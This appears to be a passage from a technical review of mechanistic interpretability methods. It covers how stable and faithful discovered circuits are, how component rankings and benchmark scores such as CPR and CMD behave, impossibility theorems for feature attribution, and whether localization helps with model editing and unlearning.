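Simple arithmetic could produce this link. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 1. If the difference starts at 2.5, patching any three neurons switches the answer, and the 12 neurons divide into four non-overlapping sets of three. If it starts at 6.5, switching the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap. An additive model fit the real effects fairly well, with a typical R² of 0.84 to 0.90. The non-overlapping subsets may therefore be different ways of pushing one sum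 past a threshold rather than separate routes to the answer.

The experiment also tests how an answer can be changed, which may differ from how the model reaches it. Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85 to 92 per cent of the logit difference, so part of the effect is general disruption. This was a pilot study by one author, with at most 11 questions per model. Yavuz chose the neurons mainly for their individual effects, patched only the last token of each prompt, and didn't check the non-overlapping subsets by having the models generate text.

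### Choosing among explanations

Researchers often choose among explanations by preferring the smallest. In the networks Méloux and colleagues studied, sparsity didn't single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. The three-edge subgraph suggests a more serious problem, because the smallest circuit may rely on a mechanism that works only when most of the model has been removed.

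Requiring more of the output to match is more promising. When Chen and colleagues trained another kind of mask on the names task to reproduce the model's full output distribution, instead of only choosing the right name, the lowest overlap between two runs rose from 6 to 34 per cent. Requiring robustness to partial restoration would rule out more explanations, but nobody can test every combination of tens of thousands of edges, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled standard for how much robustness to require.

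Chen and colleagues prefer to accept several explanations, and describe each subgraph as one valid realisation among many. Méloux and colleagues point to a precedent in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison doesn't fit A and B well, because the competing explanations predict different results when A is removed. The behaviour should survive if B is an independent mechanism, but not if A is the only mechanism. When researchers can run an experiment to distinguish two explanations, it makes more sense to run it than to accept both.

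Méloux and colleagues also discuss judging explanations by how useful they are for prediction or control, in which case uniqueness may not matter. To apply this standard, researchers have to say which predictions an explanation must get right. In Yavuz's study, the ranking of subsets by their effects was almost the same when the question was reworded, with typical correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other two-step questions, the same 12 neurons typically removed only 9 to 18 per cent of the logit difference, compared with more than 150 per cent on their own question. The neuron groups therefore help predict the effect of patching on a reworded question, but are of little use for understanding how the model answers two-step questions in general.

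## How stable is a ranking of components?

Researchers usually use influence scores to rank components, then keep those at the top and ignore the rest. For this purpose, an error in a score matters only if it changes the order.

### When do two scores establish an order?

Suppose component A has an estimated score of 0.42 with an error of at most 0.10, and component B has an estimated score of 0.30 with an error of at most 0.05. A's true score could be as low as 0.32 and B's as high as 0.35, so we can't tell which is higher. We can be sure of the order only if the gap between the two estimates is larger than the sum of their error bounds. Here the gap is 0.12 and the sum is 0.15. If A's error were at most 0.05, the sum would be 0.10 and A would certainly rank above B.

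If a pair fails this test, the order of the two components is unknown, but they aren't necessarily tied. Patching both exactly would settle the order. Other parts of the ranking may still be secure. For example, a component with a score of 0.10 ± 0.04 can't exceed 0.14, so it ranks below both A and B.

The rule needs bounds that the error can't exceed, and such bounds tend to be loose. For the one-step Hessian correction, Zhang and Wang report that the theoretical bound on the remaining error was typically 3.4 times larger than necessary in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B. A researcher who relied on these bounds would leave undecided many pairs that the estimates had ordered correctly.

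Often "± 0.10" is instead a 95 per cent confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty from using a limited sample of prompts. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.112. The gap of 0.12 is slightly larger, which is just enough to establish the order at that confidence level.

Scores that come from the same prompts are better compared prompt by prompt. If the effects of components A and B both vary between 0 and 1 but A's is always 0.02 larger, their separate confidence intervals overlap almost completely, even though A scores higher in every sample. Comparing many pairs, on the other hand, can produce false differences. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, so even if all the heads had equal effects, about 515 pairs would appear to differ at the 95 per cent level.

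### Gradient rankings against measured ones

Zhang and Wang ranked attention heads by attribution patching and by measured effect, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is the share of pairs of heads that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 for the names task in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. Attribution patching therefore ordered about 68 per cent of the pairs correctly in the first case and 86 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

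The correlation for a whole ranking can be a poor measure of how accurate the top of it is. On the names task in Pythia-410M, the correlation across all 384 heads was 0.350, but the top five heads got a perfect 1.00 on a measure that gives the most weight to the highest places. Most of the heads probably have effects near zero, and their order is mostly noise. The one-step Hessian correction hardly changed the correlation, raising it to 0.352, but it lowered the top-five score to 0.70.

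Averaging over prompts makes a ranking look more accurate than it is for any one prompt. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the top five heads in the averaged ranking got a perfect score. But in what appears to be a prompt-by-prompt comparison, attribution patching found only 47 per cent of the five most influential heads.

### Errors at the cut-off

An error in a score changes a circuit only if it moves a component across the cut-off for membership, where scores are often close together. Suppose the four strongest heads score 3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.1, while the heads ranked 19th to 22nd score 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. An error of 0.03 can change which heads are in the top 20, but not the order of the first four.

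Large errors can also push an important component out of the top ranks. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small has a measured effect of 0.765 on the names task and ranks 7th. Attribution patching estimates its effect at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. An investigator who used these estimates to keep the top 26 heads, the size of the circuit earlier researchers found for this task, would miss head 4.11.

Zhang and Wang compared the ranking from attribution patching with the measured ranking at several cut-offs. With 15, 20 or 26 heads, the attribution patching list lacked exactly one head from the measured list. The missing head must have been 4.11. The one-step correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th, which is high enough to restore it at all three cut-offs but not to place it in a top ten.

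Using exact patching only for components whose error bounds include the cut-off would save a lot of computation, but the bounds must be wide enough. The error for head 4.11 was more than three times its estimate. In this case, the reliability score was 1.32, above the usual warning threshold of 0.3.

### Finding the same circuit twice

The choice of prompts can also change a ranking. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports repeated runs of one circuit-finding procedure under many conditions. The procedure estimates each edge's effect with integrated gradients, averages the estimates over a dataset, and selects a circuit from the results. The runs covered the names task, the year task and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

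For one test, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed (a bootstrap). For two others, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, again as a share of the edges in at least one of them:

| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
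| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |

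The overall averages are 0.56, 0.79 and 0.80, but the third excludes the agreement task. Across the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

The difference between the first two columns is puzzling, because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate the effect of drawing new data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than individual edges are to sampling noise. But new datasets also have sampling noise, so this doesn't explain why their circuits agree so well. Larger new datasets might explain the agreement.

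Some of the unstable circuits also matched the full model poorly. With resampled prompts, the circuits for the names task in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for the circuits from new datasets. Many circuits were tiny, which makes the overlap sensitive to small changes. If two circuits have seven edges each and share five, their overlap is 5/9, or 0.56.

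Variation across prompts, as well as approximation error, makes a ranking unstable. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exactly measured effect across prompts was often close to half the average effect. For the plain gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Averaging over enough prompts can give a precise estimate of an edge's effect, even if the effect varies from prompt to prompt. For an edge with an average effect of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, 100 prompts give a 95 per cent margin of error of about ±0.02. Distinguishing that edge from an equally variable one with an average of 0.19 would take nearly 800 prompts if the two varied independently. Differences this small can determine which edges are kept when a circuit is selected.

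In some cases, the settings mattered more than the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the procedure on the Instruct model and compared each circuit with the most typical one. On the year task, one version produced a 10-edge circuit that shared only three edges with the typical 28-edge circuit, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20 and 19 per cent of prompts. On the names task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge, but the circuits for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts.

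The results are partly stable across settings. When the researchers varied all the settings together for the year task in GPT-2 Small, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and a handful appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. Reporting how often each edge appears would therefore be more informative than publishing one circuit.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

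Two of the seven versions found the same six edges on the names task, but one version's circuit gave a different answer from the model on 69 per cent of prompts and the other's did so on 82 per cent. This is probably because the two versions replaced the excluded edges' activations with different values. Researchers often use faithfulness to decide which of two rankings is better, so the choice of replacement values can affect that comparison too.

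Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's score can depend heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the names task recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. They replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages, while distinguishing between token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100 per cent. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

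The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent. The circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit was also roughly faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

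Miller and colleagues also argue that the right circuit is undefined until the researcher chooses an ablation. Their example is a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". Its weights come directly from a known program, so the correct algorithm isn't in doubt. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge isn't part of the circuit if the ablation replaces its activation with one from another input, because that changes nothing. Replacing the activation with zero destroys the position information, so under that ablation the edge is part of the circuit. Three circuit-finding methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model and a similar one, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to find the circuit and to define the correct answer.

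### Scoring a whole ranking

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, deal with part of this problem by fixing the contrasting prompts and the metric for everyone. They also avoid choosing a single cut-off. The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from each ranking, from 0.1 per cent of the model's edges to all of them, and calculates the faithfulness of each:

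f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. f is 0 when the circuit recovers nothing and 1 when it matches the full model's logit difference. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. A second score, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

The horizontal axis depends on a counting convention. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that an included component counts as all its outgoing edges, and an included neuron counts as the corresponding fraction of its component's outgoing edges.

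Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so f can rise far above 1 at some circuit sizes and offset low values at others. Second, the ten sizes are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the area is computed on a linear one. The step from half the edges to all of them therefore covers half the width of the graph, while circuits with up to 10 per cent of the edges cover less than a tenth. A random ranking that recovers nothing until it includes half the edges still scores about 0.25, because f must reach 1 when the circuit is the whole model.

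Two invented rankings show how the flaws combine. Ranking A matches the model exactly (f = 1) at every circuit size. Ranking B has an f of 0 with up to 20 per cent of the edges, 3 with half of them and 1 with all of them. A's CPR is 1.00, while B's is 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45. B scores higher, although A reproduces the model's preference with a thousandth of the model's edges. CMD, for which lower is better, correctly favours A, with 0 for A and 1.15 for B.

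This problem appears in real scores. When Arora and colleagues wrote their paper, their method led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, and the next best had 1.95. A ranking whose circuits all matched the model would score 1, so both methods must have found circuits with much larger logit differences than the model. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, which is a reasonable use for it, and recommend CMD for explaining the whole algorithm.

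Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying components that work against the answer. Suppose the contributions are +3, −2.5 and +1, for a total of 1.5. Adding them in order of absolute size gives values of f of 2, 0.33 and 1, so CMD penalises this correct ranking at the first two steps.

Arora and colleagues propose a score called compactness, which replaces f with accuracy (the share of prompts on which the circuit prefers the right answer) and uses a logarithmic scale for size. On this scale, circuits with up to 10 per cent of the edges make up two-thirds of the width. This fixes both flaws, but accuracy is unaffected by changes in the logits that are too small to change the preferred answer.

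### Intervals, tests and certificates

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their results for resampled prompts, only GPT-2 Small on subject–verb agreement reaches it. The same resamples can also be used to calculate confidence intervals for individual scores, or how often one component ranks above another. These calculations show how much the results depend on which prompts the researcher drew, assuming those prompts represent the behaviour of interest. They don't detect an error that is the same in every resample.

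Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test a finished circuit instead. Their three strictest tests start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other about half the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
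- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than edges from random paths added to the circuit for comparison.

Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, one for repeating earlier text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the test for minimality. The circuits for the names and year tasks failed all three. Shi and colleagues found that the discovered circuits were still far from random subnetworks.

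A pass means only that the data didn't provide strong evidence against the ideal, so a circuit is more likely to pass when it is tested on few prompts. The equivalence test also ignores how much better or worse the circuit does. If the model's logit difference is always 3, a circuit that gives 3.1 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest would pass, despite being wrong half the time.

A more flexible test is whether the circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90 per cent. Passing is positive evidence, but it can be easy if almost every random circuit fails. All these tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found, so they don't show whether the same method would find it again.

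In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run circuit discovery on datasets with randomly deleted examples and leave a component undecided when the results aren't clear enough. This gives them a stability certificate, which is a proof that the circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset.

A simplified version shows why such a proof is possible. Suppose each run uses a random tenth of the prompts, and 75 per cent of the runs select a certain edge. Changing one prompt affects only the 10 per cent of runs that include it, so at least 65 per cent still select the edge. Changing two prompts affects at most 19 per cent of the runs, which leaves at least 56 per cent. Changing three could affect 27 per cent and cost the edge its majority, so the guarantee covers at most two changes. An edge with 52 per cent of the votes could lose its majority after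 a single change, so the method should leave it undecided.

Anani and colleagues report that their certified circuits are also smaller and work better on unfamiliar data. The guarantee covers only specified changes to one dataset and doesn't extend to other ablations or output metrics.

### Stable but wrong

A ranking can easily be stable without being accurate. Ranking components by layer number, for example, would give the same result on every dataset and pass any test of stability. Single ablation, a method used in practice, can fail in a similar way. Suppose that on every prompt the output behaves like min(1, a + b), where a and b are the contributions of two components and both equal 1. Removing either component alone doesn't change the output, so both score exactly 0 in every resample, although the output needs at least one of them.

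The gradient approximation can err in the same direction on most prompts. If attribution patching underestimates head 4.11 on most prompts, almost every resample of those prompts will rank the head too low, and the confidence interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value. Patching even a few components exactly would be a better check than another hundred resamples.

A method can consistently return one accurate circuit even when others would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish instability from non-identifiability, since noise can make results unstable even if only one circuit is correct. In GPT-2 Small, the overlaps between resampled circuits sometimes formed separate clusters. The method may have been switching between alternative circuits, or a few edges may just have been close to the cut-off. Chen and colleagues found two subgraphs for the names task,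 and a method that always returned the first would have a perfect overlap score without revealing the second.

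## Do high scores predict what happens when parameters are changed?

A researcher might use a ranking of components to decide which to delete, edit or retrain. A score that predicts the effect of deletion well can still be a poor guide to editing and retraining, because the three change a component in different ways. Deletion sets it to a fixed value such as zero, editing gives it whatever value best produces a chosen output, and retraining uses gradient descent to find new values over many steps.

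Suppose an output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 3 and 0 and inputs of 1 and 10, so y is 3. Deleting w₁ removes the whole output and deleting w₂ changes nothing, so a deletion score ranks w₁ first. But changing w₂ from 0 to 0.2 is enough to raise y to 5, while w₁ would have to change from 3 to 5. If gradient descent retrains both weights towards a target of 5, it moves w₂ ten times as far as w₁, because its input is ten times as large. About 99 per cent of the increase in y then comes from w₂, even though its deletion score was 0.

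### A theorem about local changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near its current input. The theorem covers scores that are both complete (they add up to the total change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley value, have both properties.

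The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the model must come from a class rich enough to combine any behaviour in that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Each function in the table consists of one or two straight lines:

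| Function | From 0 to 0.8 | Above 0.8 | Score | Effect of raising the input from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | +0.1 |
| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.25x | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 − 0.25x | x | 0 | +0.1 |

A, B and C have the same score but respond differently to the change, while A and D respond identically but have different scores. The proof constructs functions like these for any two local behaviours a user might want to distinguish. If a test based on the scores recognises every falling function at least 80 per cent of the time, it mistakes some rising functions for falling ones just as often, so its worst-case performance is no better than random guessing.

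The score correctly predicts the effect of resetting the single input to its baseline, which is equivalent to deleting it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns smaller changes. With several inputs, completeness doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for deletion, as in the min(1, a + b) example. The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, which aren't complete. In the table, the slopes at 1 are 1, −1, 0 and 1, all correct. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes.

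The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores fail on any particular trained network. But failures can be common even in a simple family of functions. One example is f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so they have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time.

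Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The team suggests querying the model directly at many nearby inputs instead, which is reliable but can be slow. In one example with 10 inputs, detecting over 90 per cent of sensitive models with no false alarms takes about 20,000 evaluations.

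All these results are about a model's inputs. They can also apply to internal components if one treats the activations as inputs to the rest of the network and the rest of the network meets the same conditions.

### Training the scores themselves

Matryoshka Attribution, the method that Arora and colleagues proposed in 2026, learns its scores by trial instead of calculating them from a fixed formula. At each training step, it draws a circuit size k at random and gives every component a mask value between 0 and 1:

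mask value = σ(score + c).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the method sets c so that the mask values add up to k. A component with a mask value of 0.7 keeps 70 per cent of its original activation and takes the other 30 per cent from its activation on a contrasting prompt. The method then measures how well the model still performs the task and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

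Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a circuit of size 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for size 2. Every mask value rises with circuit size, but the order stays the same, so the final ranking gives a series of nested circuits, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

All the scores start at 0, so at the first step every component has the same mask value, k/n for n components. This value sets a point between the contrasting and original states, and the method takes the gradient there. Averaging over many values of k combines gradients along the whole path between the two states, much as integrated gradients does. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of ordinary gradient descent gives, on average, a weighted version of the integrated-gradients scores, shifted so that their mean is zero. Further training changes the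 path, because components with higher scores keep more of their own activations.

This method led the localisation benchmark by a wide margin. On the paper's compactness score, it was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component. Drawing small circuits more often during training put it ahead but lowered its benchmark score somewhat.

Arora and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to their method. One is that completeness is irrelevant because only the order of the scores matters, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order. This reason isn't enough to avoid the problem the theorem identifies. Subtracting the mean from integrated-gradients scores also breaks completeness, but the shifted scores contain no information that the originals lacked, so they can't support a better test.

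Their other reason is more convincing. The method directly optimises the outcome the user cares about, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But this justifies trusting the scores only for that outcome. A ranking trained to keep a task working when other components are replaced may not predict the effect of deleting one component from the intact model.

Arora and colleagues applied the same method to weights and found that restoring about 1 per cent of a finetuned model's weights to their earlier values reversed a behaviour that finetuning had produced. The scores had been trained on resets of this kind, so the result is good evidence that they predict the effects of resets, but not that they predict the effects of other edits or of retraining.

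### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) is the best-known test of whether influence scores help with editing. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing, the noise-based patching that Zhang and Nanda examined, to choose which layers to edit when changing a fact. The tracing effect is the share of the right answer's lost probability that patching restores. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there.

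Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP outputs in groups of five adjacent layers. They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes one MLP matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured success as the rise in that answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

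At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The team also used regressions to predict edit success across layers:

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are less decisive than they look. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others.

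Tracing had more scope to help in further experiments, where Hase and colleagues used three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 per cent. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which closely resembles causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

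One explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. They acknowledge that this idea is complicated by evidence that layers aren't interchangeable, since swapping them badly damages a model.

They also argue that tracing shows where information passes through the model, whereas editing requires knowing where a change can redirect the output. Tracing can still be useful for other choices, such as which token to edit. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The study covers short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so it can't rule out a closer connection between tracing and editing elsewhere.

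### Edits at randomly chosen heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked, conversely, whether an edit that works at a chosen location shows that the behaviour is located there. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They chose the 16 heads from which a simple classifier could best tell true answers from false ones. This method doesn't use influence scores to locate the behaviour, but the same reasoning applies when researchers validate an influence ranking by editing.

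Wang and Veitch tried a simple edit that shifted the heads' activations from their average for false answers towards their average for true ones. It worked much better on the 16 chosen heads than on random sets of 16, which seemed to confirm the choice. But the edit and the choice of heads both relied on the same activations. If a head's classifier is poor, the estimate of which way to shift its activations may also be noisy, so the simple edit could fail on that head even if a better one would work.

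Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as finetuning the attention output matrices throughout the model, but editing random heads often worked just as well. They then tried 24 randomly selected heads one at a time, and five matched the model-wide finetuning. The classifier had not ranked any of those five highly.

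This is strong evidence that a successful edit doesn't identify a unique location. The chosen heads may still have a special role, and they were slightly better for changing the model's preferences among fixed answers. The result also shows that comparison with random components, a common control, depends on the quality of the edit. A weak edit can make the selected components look special when a better edit would work almost as well elsewhere.

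### Retraining and relearning

Unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a model by further training. Many methods first identify the weights that seem to store that knowledge, then update only those weights. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2025) tested this approach in controlled experiments and concluded that there is no strictly determined set of parameters that must change for unlearning to work.

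Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores its knowledge, so it is hard to test whether such methods choose the right weights. Comparing one locating method with another only shows whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing the storage location themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could update all the eligible weights.

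The unlearning methods then had to remove details belonging to three groups and preserve those of the other three. To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues calculated how often a random weight from the right location showed stronger signs of deliberate change than a random weight from elsewhere. Guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A version called OracleGrad, which was given the right location and restricted to it, scored 0.915.

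Despite its poor precision, SimNPO suppressed the email addresses nearly as well as OracleGrad, though it did more damage to the model's general abilities. The team then finetuned the edited models on other personal details and tried 200 times to extract the removed ones. The difference was clearer here for email addresses, where models edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driving licences.

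These results qualify the earlier negative findings. Knowing the right weights may not be necessary for changing the output, but it may help the change last. But OracleGrad and SimNPO also use different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing which weights to change. These models had also been forced to store each group's details in a small set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store knowledge so locally.

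*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) explains why the location of a change could affect how long it lasts. It distinguishes the MLPs that look up a fact from later components that extract the answer. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact is still present in the model's activations, and an attacker might extract it another way. The paper therefore proposes editing the lookup stage. Causal tracing and attribution patching may not select this stage because they rank components by their effect on the output.

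Even a ranking that finds the right weights may not predict the side effects of changing them. Suppose deleting component A lowers both an unwanted behaviour and a useful one by 3, while deleting B lowers the unwanted behaviour by 2 and leaves the useful one unchanged. A ranking for the unwanted behaviour puts A first, but B may be the better one to delete.

How much a model's representations overlap also affects the damage from unlearning. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models with more separate representations achieved a better balance between forgetting and retaining knowledge.

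### What a successful change shows

Someone who understands how a part of a model works can also edit it by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues did this as a proof of concept in their four-layer language model, using the pieces they had divided its weights into. They rewrote the part of its computation involved in predicting emotions, and they describe the result as a predictable, interpretable change.

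A hand-written edit can be better evidence for an explanation than a trained edit. Training searches through many possible changes until it finds one that works, and Wang and Veitch's results show that it can succeed in many places in the model. If researchers use an explanation to specify an edit and predict its effect in advance, the test has a real chance of showing that the explanation is wrong. Even if the prediction is correct, changing another part might have produced the same effect, and the edit might also change other behaviours.

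A successful change shows that editing the chosen part is enough to alter the behaviour, but the behaviour may normally come from somewhere else. Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of an unwanted answer and component B adds nothing. Editing B to subtract 3 cancels A's contribution, even though B played no part in the original behaviour. If later training undoes the change to B, the unwanted answer returns, because A still produces it.

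Deleting A and B separately in the original model would distinguish them in this case, since only deleting A removes the answer. If components were redundant, the test would also have to delete them together. Someone who only needs to suppress the answer can edit either component, but should check that the change survives further training. Claiming that the model normally produces the answer at B requires evidence from the unedited model.
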